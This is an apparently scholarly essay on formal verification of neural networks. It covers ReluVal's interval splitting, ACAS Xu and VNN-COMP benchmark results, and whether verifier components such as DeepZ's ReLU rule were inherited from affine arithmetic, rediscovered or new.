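For each box, ReluVal computes bounds with its symbolic intervals. If the bounds don't prove the property, it runs the network on the midpoint to check for a counterexample. If the midpoint isn't one, ReluVal halves the range of one input. It bounds the output's derivative with respect to each input, multiplies the largest possible size of that derivative by the input's width, and splits the input with the highest product. If a derivative can't change sign on the box, ReluVal replaces that input's range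 with its two endpoints.

The rule for choosing which input to split is only a heuristic. On the small network, the products are 4 for x1 and 2 for x2, so ReluVal would halve x1 first. Its symbolic intervals reduce to plain intervals on this network, so halving x1 leaves the upper bound at 4.

Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with the exact solver Reluplex on the ten properties from the Reluplex paper. The table gives six of them, with times in seconds:

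| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45 | over 443,560 | 14,603 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 |
| 3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 | 47 |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 |
| 10 | 1 | 23,683 | 11 |

The ReluVal paper reports an average speedup of 200 times over Reluplex, but a few very large ratios dominate that average. Over all ten properties, ReluVal took 49 hours and Reluplex at least 314, so ReluVal was at least 6.4 times faster. ReluVal also ran on several cores (the paper mentions both 8 and 16), which it can use to check separate boxes in parallel.

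The most direct evidence that tighter enclosures save work is a test of ReluVal's parts. Replacing plain intervals with symbolic ones reduced the average number of successive halvings, or depth, by up to 49% and the running time by 99.99%. A smaller depth can save this much time because each level of halving can double the number of boxes. A full tree of depth 26 ends in 67 million boxes, while one of depth 13 ends in 8,192, about 0.01% as many. Choosing which input to split by its influence, instead of taking the inputs in turn, reduced the depth by 11% and the time by up to 96%.

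The loop can also map where a property holds. In one test, Wang and colleagues fixed four inputs and checked whether a network advised a strong right turn at every distance from 400 to 10,000. ReluVal divided the range into about 262,000 pieces, proved the property for distances up to 6,402, and found violations beyond that.

Their convergence argument understates the number of boxes that splitting requires. They show that dividing each input range into N parts makes the error bound N times smaller, but their formula combines only N boxes, which lie along the diagonal of the region. Covering the whole region takes Nᵈ boxes for d inputs. For plain intervals on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, reducing the error bound tenfold by splitting every input range therefore takes 100,000 boxes.

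This kind of splitting is impractical for images, because halving each of the 784 pixel ranges of an MNIST image once would give about 10²³⁶ boxes. On an MNIST network with two layers of 512 neurons, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images safe when each pixel could change by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, but only 721 when it could change by 2. In the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues wrote that the efficiency of halving inputs "decreases drastically" as the number of inputs grows, and Neurify splits neurons instead.

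### ACAS Xu in 2026

The ten original properties now make up 186 tasks in the VNN-COMP competition, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The results that Ladner and colleagues report for 2026 include tools that combine loose bounds with splitting and tight bounds without it:

| Verifier | Bounds | Splitting | Proved, of 139 | Counterexamples, of 47 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SuperSimple | CROWN and α-CROWN | none | 54 | 38 |
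| Agate | intervals | inputs | 85 | 0 |
| CORA | zonotopes | inputs and neurons | 137 | 47 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | inputs, on small problems | 139 | 47 |
| α,β-CROWN | optimised linear bounds | inputs or neurons | 139 | 47 |

Agate is an unfinished prototype, and a bug invalidated its counterexamples. Even so, intervals with splitting proved more properties than much tighter bounds without it. Tighter bounds did save time, though. The properties in the first 46 tasks all hold, but Agate proved only three of them, taking 38 to 97 seconds on each. PyRAT took about 1.2 seconds on each of those three and at most 2.8 seconds on each of the other 43.

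The first 45 tasks appear to be property 1 on the 45 networks. PyRAT took about 73 seconds in total on these tasks, while ReluVal took 14,603 seconds in 2018. Newer hardware accounts for part of the difference.

Some current verifiers discard parts of a box as well as halving it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in α,β-CROWN that removes the parts of a subproblem where no violation is possible. According to its developers, this can reduce both problem size and running time by more than half in verifying the stability of neural network controllers. CORA instead repeatedly tightens an enclosure of the inputs that might be unsafe.

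The original ACAS Xu tasks no longer distinguish the best tools from one another. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with an AI coding assistant, also solved all 186. On a newer set of 50 tasks, α,β-CROWN solved all of them, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32.

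## Which parts were inherited, rediscovered or new

Network verifiers share many formulas with affine arithmetic, but a match alone doesn't show where a formula came from. For each component, we can check whether the formulas match, which came first, whether the later paper cites the earlier work directly or through other papers, and whether it presents the component as new. We call a component inherited if the formulas match and citations connect them, rediscovered if they match but no citations connect them, and new if we find no older match. "Rediscovered" is the least certain label, because people also learn from talks, code and colleagues, which reference lists don't record.

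### What the reference lists contain

| Paper | Work on affine arithmetic it cites | Other older sources | What the authors present as new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI2, Gehr and colleagues | none | Taylor1+, zonotope intersection, the Apron library | abstract interpretation for networks |
| ReluVal, Wang and colleagues | de Figueiredo and Stolfi, 2004 | books and papers on interval analysis | symbolic intervals |
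| DeepZ, Singh and colleagues | none | Taylor1+, Miné on rounding | rules for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh |
| DeepPoly, Singh and colleagues | none | Taylor1+, the polyhedra domain, Miné | the abstract domain |
| Krukowski and colleagues | de Figueiredo and Stolfi, 2004 | Berz and Makino, Neumaier, Lohner | affine arithmetic for networks, control of rounding |

AI2, DeepZ and DeepPoly all come from ETH Zurich. All three papers cite the 2009 paper on Taylor1+, which cites Comba and Stolfi, so they are two citations away from affine arithmetic. Gehr and colleagues openly draw on program analysis, presenting abstract interpretation as a way to apply decades of existing research to networks. AI2 uses a public library for its zonotopes.

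Neurify, Fast-Lin and CROWN developed from different sources. Wang and colleagues name their own ReluVal as a source for Neurify, along with a 2017 paper in which Rüdiger Ehlers encloses each unstable ReLU in a triangle and passes the constraints to a linear solver. Wong and Kolter started from the dual of a linear program. CROWN is a follow-up to Fast-Lin, and auto_LiRPA builds on CROWN. Much of this work treats the problem as optimisation, where replacing a difficult constraint with a linear one is routine.

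Citation gaps also predate network verification. In 1993, Comba and Stolfi didn't cite Hansen's 1975 method, and in 1998, Kühn didn't cite Comba and Stolfi.

### DeepZ

DeepZ is a mixed case. Singh and colleagues write that the zonotope domain "builds on affine arithmetic", and they describe an affine form using noise symbols and "partial deviations". Stolfi and de Figueiredo use both terms in their 2003 introduction, whereas the AI2 paper calls the symbols "error terms". The vocabulary evidently came with the method, so DeepZ's affine forms are inherited even without a direct citation.

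Singh and colleagues call their rules for the ReLU, sigmoid and tanh "the novel contribution of this work", but the ReLU rule is affine arithmetic's Chebyshev approximation, and they chose it by the same smallest-area criterion as Stolfi and de Figueiredo. They seem to have rediscovered the rule independently. The criterion is a natural one for anybody who has drawn the parallelogram, and they find the answer by comparing two area formulas, which they wouldn't have needed if they had known the construction from a chord and a tangent.

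The rule wasn't entirely new to network verification either, since its edges are the two lines of Fast-Lin, which Singh and colleagues cite.

Neurify uses the same lines, but Wang and colleagues justify them by their "least maximum distance" from the ReLU, which is the Chebyshev criterion. If an upper line is never more than g above the function, lowering it by g/2 gives a line that stays within g/2 of the function, so g is at least twice the Chebyshev error. So in 2018 one group minimised the area and another the largest distance, and both criteria give the same lines. Wang and colleagues describe Fast-Lin as concurrent work with a similar relaxation. Counting Wong and Kolter, four groups arrived at these lines within about a year, so rediscovery is plausible.

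DeepZ's rule for sigmoid and tanh is the min-range approximation, which Chan described in 2007. Here too, the formulas match but no citation connects the two works.

Stolfi noted the overlap in his annotated bibliography of work that uses affine arithmetic. His entry on DeepT, the transformer verifier of Bonaert and colleagues, begins "Uses AA, that they call zonotope." The remark is accurate, although de Figueiredo and Stolfi had themselves written in 2002 that affine arithmetic is zonotope arithmetic. He adds that the transformers are "NOT electrical transformers but some AI or neural network thing", a useful clarification because engineers had used affine arithmetic to analyse circuits since at least 2000. His entry on DeepZ has no comment and only quotes the sentence in which Singh and colleagues call affine arithmetic an attractive candidate for verifying networks, an idea they credit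 to AI2.

### ReluVal

In their work on ReluVal, Wang and colleagues cite a paper on affine arithmetic, but only in connection with the dependency problem. They then introduce symbolic intervals as one of their core contributions against that problem, which the cited authors had addressed with affine arithmetic.

Their first example is a network that computes 2x − x for x in [0, 1]. Plain intervals give [−1, 2], while symbolic intervals simplify the expression to x and give [0, 1]. Affine arithmetic also gives [0, 1], since it writes x as 0.5 + 0.5ε and 2x − x reduces to the same form. Stolfi and de Figueiredo use almost the same example, 3x − x = 2x, to explain the benefit of affine forms.

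ReluVal's pairs of equations also resemble Tupper's 1996 arithmetic, which Wang and colleagues don't cite. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* relates these equations to star sets, which, like zonotopes, are built from generators. Similar objects now have several names, which makes the older work harder to find.

Wang and colleagues also believed that ReluVal was the first system to use interval arithmetic for formal guarantees about a network's security. But they wrote in their Neurify paper that Ehlers had used plain interval propagation in 2017 to find the input ranges of ReLUs. Ehlers passed those ranges to a solver, so the claim holds only for systems that rely on intervals for the proof itself.

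ReluVal chooses which input to split using the "smear function" from interval optimisation, for which the ReluVal paper cites Kearfott's work, including a 1990 paper with Novoa. Its convergence proof also relies on a theorem from a textbook by Moore, Kearfott and Cloud.

### Affine arithmetic arrives again in 2024

Krukowski and colleagues, by contrast, know the older literature on affine arithmetic, Taylor models and the wrapping effect, and set out to apply it to neural networks. But they mention DeepZ only as an example of certified training, and they don't compare their bounds with those of any zonotope verifier.

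For an unstable ReLU with input range [l, u], they use a line of slope τ · u/(u − l) plus a new noise symbol, where τ is an adjustable number between 0 and 1. The lower edge of the parallelogram passes through the origin and the upper edge through (u, u). The error is therefore (1 − slope) · u/2, which is smallest when τ = 1, and this setting gives exactly DeepZ's rule. Singh and colleagues had searched the same family of parallelograms in 2018.

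Krukowski and colleagues instead set τ to about u/(u − l), which they found to work well in experiments. This number is the best value for the slope, but τ multiplies the slope, so the result is its square. If λ = u/(u − l), the error becomes

(1 − λ²) · u/2 = (1 + λ) · (1 − λ) · u/2,

which is 1 + λ times DeepZ's error. For an input z in [−2, 2], the two settings compare as follows:

| | τ = 1, as in DeepZ | τ = u/(u − l) | True range |
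| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope | 0.5 | 0.25 | |
| Error | 0.5 | 0.75 | |
| Range of ReLU(z) | [−1, 2] | [−0.5, 2] | [0, 2] |
| Range of ReLU(z) − z/2 | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 2] | [0, 1] |
| Range of y in the two-ReLU network | [−1, 3] | [−0.5, 3.5] | [0, 2] |

The smaller slope narrows the range of a single ReLU, so it can look better in a test that measures only that range. It gives much worse bounds when the ReLU's output later cancels against its input, as in ReLU(z) − z/2. In the two-ReLU network it shifts the range without narrowing it. This is the familiar choice between the Chebyshev and min-range approximations, with a slope somewhere between the two.

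Two of their claims to be first are wrong. They write that the wrapping effect was "previously an unexplored area" for neural networks, but zonotope verifiers had avoided wrapping in linear layers since 2018, usually without using the word, and Verisig 2.0 had addressed it by name in 2021. They also believed that theirs was the first method to deal with rounding errors and obtain guaranteed bounds, but DeepZ had done so in 2018. ReluVal also rounded outward, and its developers found that some counterexamples reported by the solver Reluplex were false because of rounding.

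Their experiments are still useful. They took points close to a network's decision boundary, perturbed them, and measured the width of the output probabilities. For larger perturbations, interval bound propagation often gave a width of 1, the full range of a probability. Affine arithmetic gave much narrower ranges. On the larger convolutional networks for MNIST, its ranges were close to those found by running 1,000 random points through the network, which any sound bound must contain. *Doubleton arithmetic* gave nearly identical bounds. This method, which comes from rigorous integration, keeps the accumulated errors in a separate, often rotated, coordinate system. But its computing time grows with the cube of the layer width, and it was too slow for the large networks.

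They also derived an enclosure for softmax that uses the tangent at the centre and bounds the error with second derivatives. To limit the dependency problem, it divides the numerator and denominator by the same exponential, so that only differences between scores remain and shared noise symbols can cancel.

### Testing the case for novelty

The shared core is therefore old. It consists of linear forms with shared symbols, exact handling of linear layers and a parallelogram around each nonlinear function. The strongest candidates for novelty are how verifiers choose their bounds, the size of the networks they handle and the use of the bounds in training.

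Tupper's arithmetic and the polyhedra domain already allowed separate upper and lower slopes. These aren't always better. DeepPoly, which uses them, proved more than DeepZ in most tests by Singh and colleagues, but at a perturbation of 0.008, DeepZ proved slightly more on a small CIFAR-10 network trained with DiffAI. DeepPoly was up to 7 times faster than DeepZ on fully connected CIFAR-10 networks but slower on small convolutional ones.

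Back-substitution has a stronger claim to being new. Miné's method is a partial precedent, but the verifiers choose between a neuron's two bounding lines only after terms have cancelled, which Hansen's, Tupper's and Miné's methods do not do. However, linear programming duality leads to the same bounds.

Optimising the slopes for the final result also looks new. Stolfi and de Figueiredo noted that an affine approximation in n noise symbols has n + 1 degrees of freedom. They left the choice of approximation to the programmer, but recommended the one with the smallest local error. α-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes to tighten the final bound.

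Chan's 2007 thesis already covered affine arithmetic on GPUs, but the scale of neural network verification is new. Rump and Kashiwagi's linear system had 20 equations, while DeepZ handled a network with 88,500 hidden units. This scale is possible partly because networks have a simple structure. Gehr and colleagues observe that work on the robustness of programs dealt with small programs containing loops and arrays, whereas networks resemble very large circuits. A verifier for an ordinary feed-forward network needs only a fast rule for linear layers and a few rules for activation functions.

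Training through the bounds is the clearest addition. In the older applications, the function was fixed and a programmer could only rewrite its formula or enclose it more tightly, whereas a network's weights can be trained to give tighter bounds. AI2 was first used to measure the effect of training. On 20 images, perturbed in the direction of a standard attack, adversarial training raised the average perturbation that AI2 could certify from 0.026 to 0.209. In the ReluVal paper, Wang and colleagues suggested training on intervals as future work, and DiffAI and interval bound propagation did this the same year. In tests by Mao and colleagues, such training made the interval bounds hundreds of times tighter relative to the best possible box.

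These are the resulting verdicts:

| Component | Closest older work | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affine forms in AI2 and DeepZ | Hansen, 1975; Comba and Stolfi, 1993 | inherited through program analysis |
| AI2's split and join at a ReLU | program analysis, including Taylor1+ | inherited |
| Parallelogram around a ReLU | Chebyshev rule, 1993 | rediscovered several times |
| DeepZ's sigmoid and tanh rule | min-range rule | rediscovered |
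| Two linear equations in the inputs | Tupper, 1996 | rediscovered |
| DeepT's merging of noise symbols | interval conversion, 1993; Girard, 2005 | old operation, different selection rule |
| Rounding in DeepZ and DeepPoly | Miné, 2004 | inherited |
| ReluVal's choice of input to split | Kearfott and Novoa, 1990 | inherited |
| Taylor models in Verisig 2.0 | Berz and Makino, after Lanford and Eckmann | inherited |
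| Back-substitution with a choice of line | Miné, 2004 and 2006 | new, with a partial precedent |
| Slopes optimised for the final bound | none found | new |
| Training through the bounds | none found | new |

### What the missing links cost

Missing citations matter to the people who did the earlier work, but their practical effect depends on what later researchers would have done differently had they known about it. ReluVal is the clearest example. It discarded its equation for most unstable ReLUs, although affine arithmetic already had a standard method for approximating a function with a line and bounding the error. Neurify introduced such lines later the same year, so the delay was only months.

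Wang and colleagues write that ReluVal rounds every interval and symbolic interval outward, but their example is an ordinary interval. A symbolic interval is harder to round because its bounds are equations. If the upper equation is x/3, rounding the coefficient up to 0.34 raises the bound where x is positive but lowers it where x is negative. At x = −1 the result is −0.34, which is below the true value of −1/3 and so is not an upper bound. Comba and Stolfi had warned about this problem in 1993.

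DeepZ's min-range rule for the sigmoid can also have a much larger error than the chord-slope rule that Rump and Kashiwagi use. This doesn't show how many more images DeepZ would have verified with the chord-slope rule, because min-range sometimes gives better results over several steps. But the older literature contained both rules and examples of when each is better, which would have been a good reason to test both.

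In another case, knowing the older remedy might not have changed the newer method. For a ReLU with input range [−1, 3], DeepPoly uses the input itself as the lower line and records −1 as the output's lower bound, although a ReLU's output is never negative. A second ReLU applied directly to this output then counts as unstable. INTLAB would intersect the range with the ordinary interval [0, 3], which would make the second ReLU stable. Singh and colleagues considered the bound of 0 but rejected it because they require the numerical range to contain everything the lower and upper lines allow, and they rely on this for efficiency.

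"An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks" proved that a network still recognises a particular handwritten 3 after a perturbation of up to 0.001 per pixel and any rotation between −45 and 65 degrees, apparently the first proof of this kind. The method divided the angles into 220 ranges of half a degree, split each range into 300 parts for interval arithmetic, and enclosed the images from each half-degree range in a box. The proof took about eight minutes. A box treats the pixels as independent, even though they all depend on the same angle. Affine arithmetic could have given the angle its own noise symbol, shared by every pixel, and might have needed fewer pieces.

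The missing links also led to weak comparisons. Neumaier had complained about comparisons with naive intervals. Twenty-two years later, Krukowski and colleagues used interval bound propagation as their main baseline, with doubletons as the only other enclosure. Running DeepZ on the same networks would have shown whether their choice of τ was an improvement.
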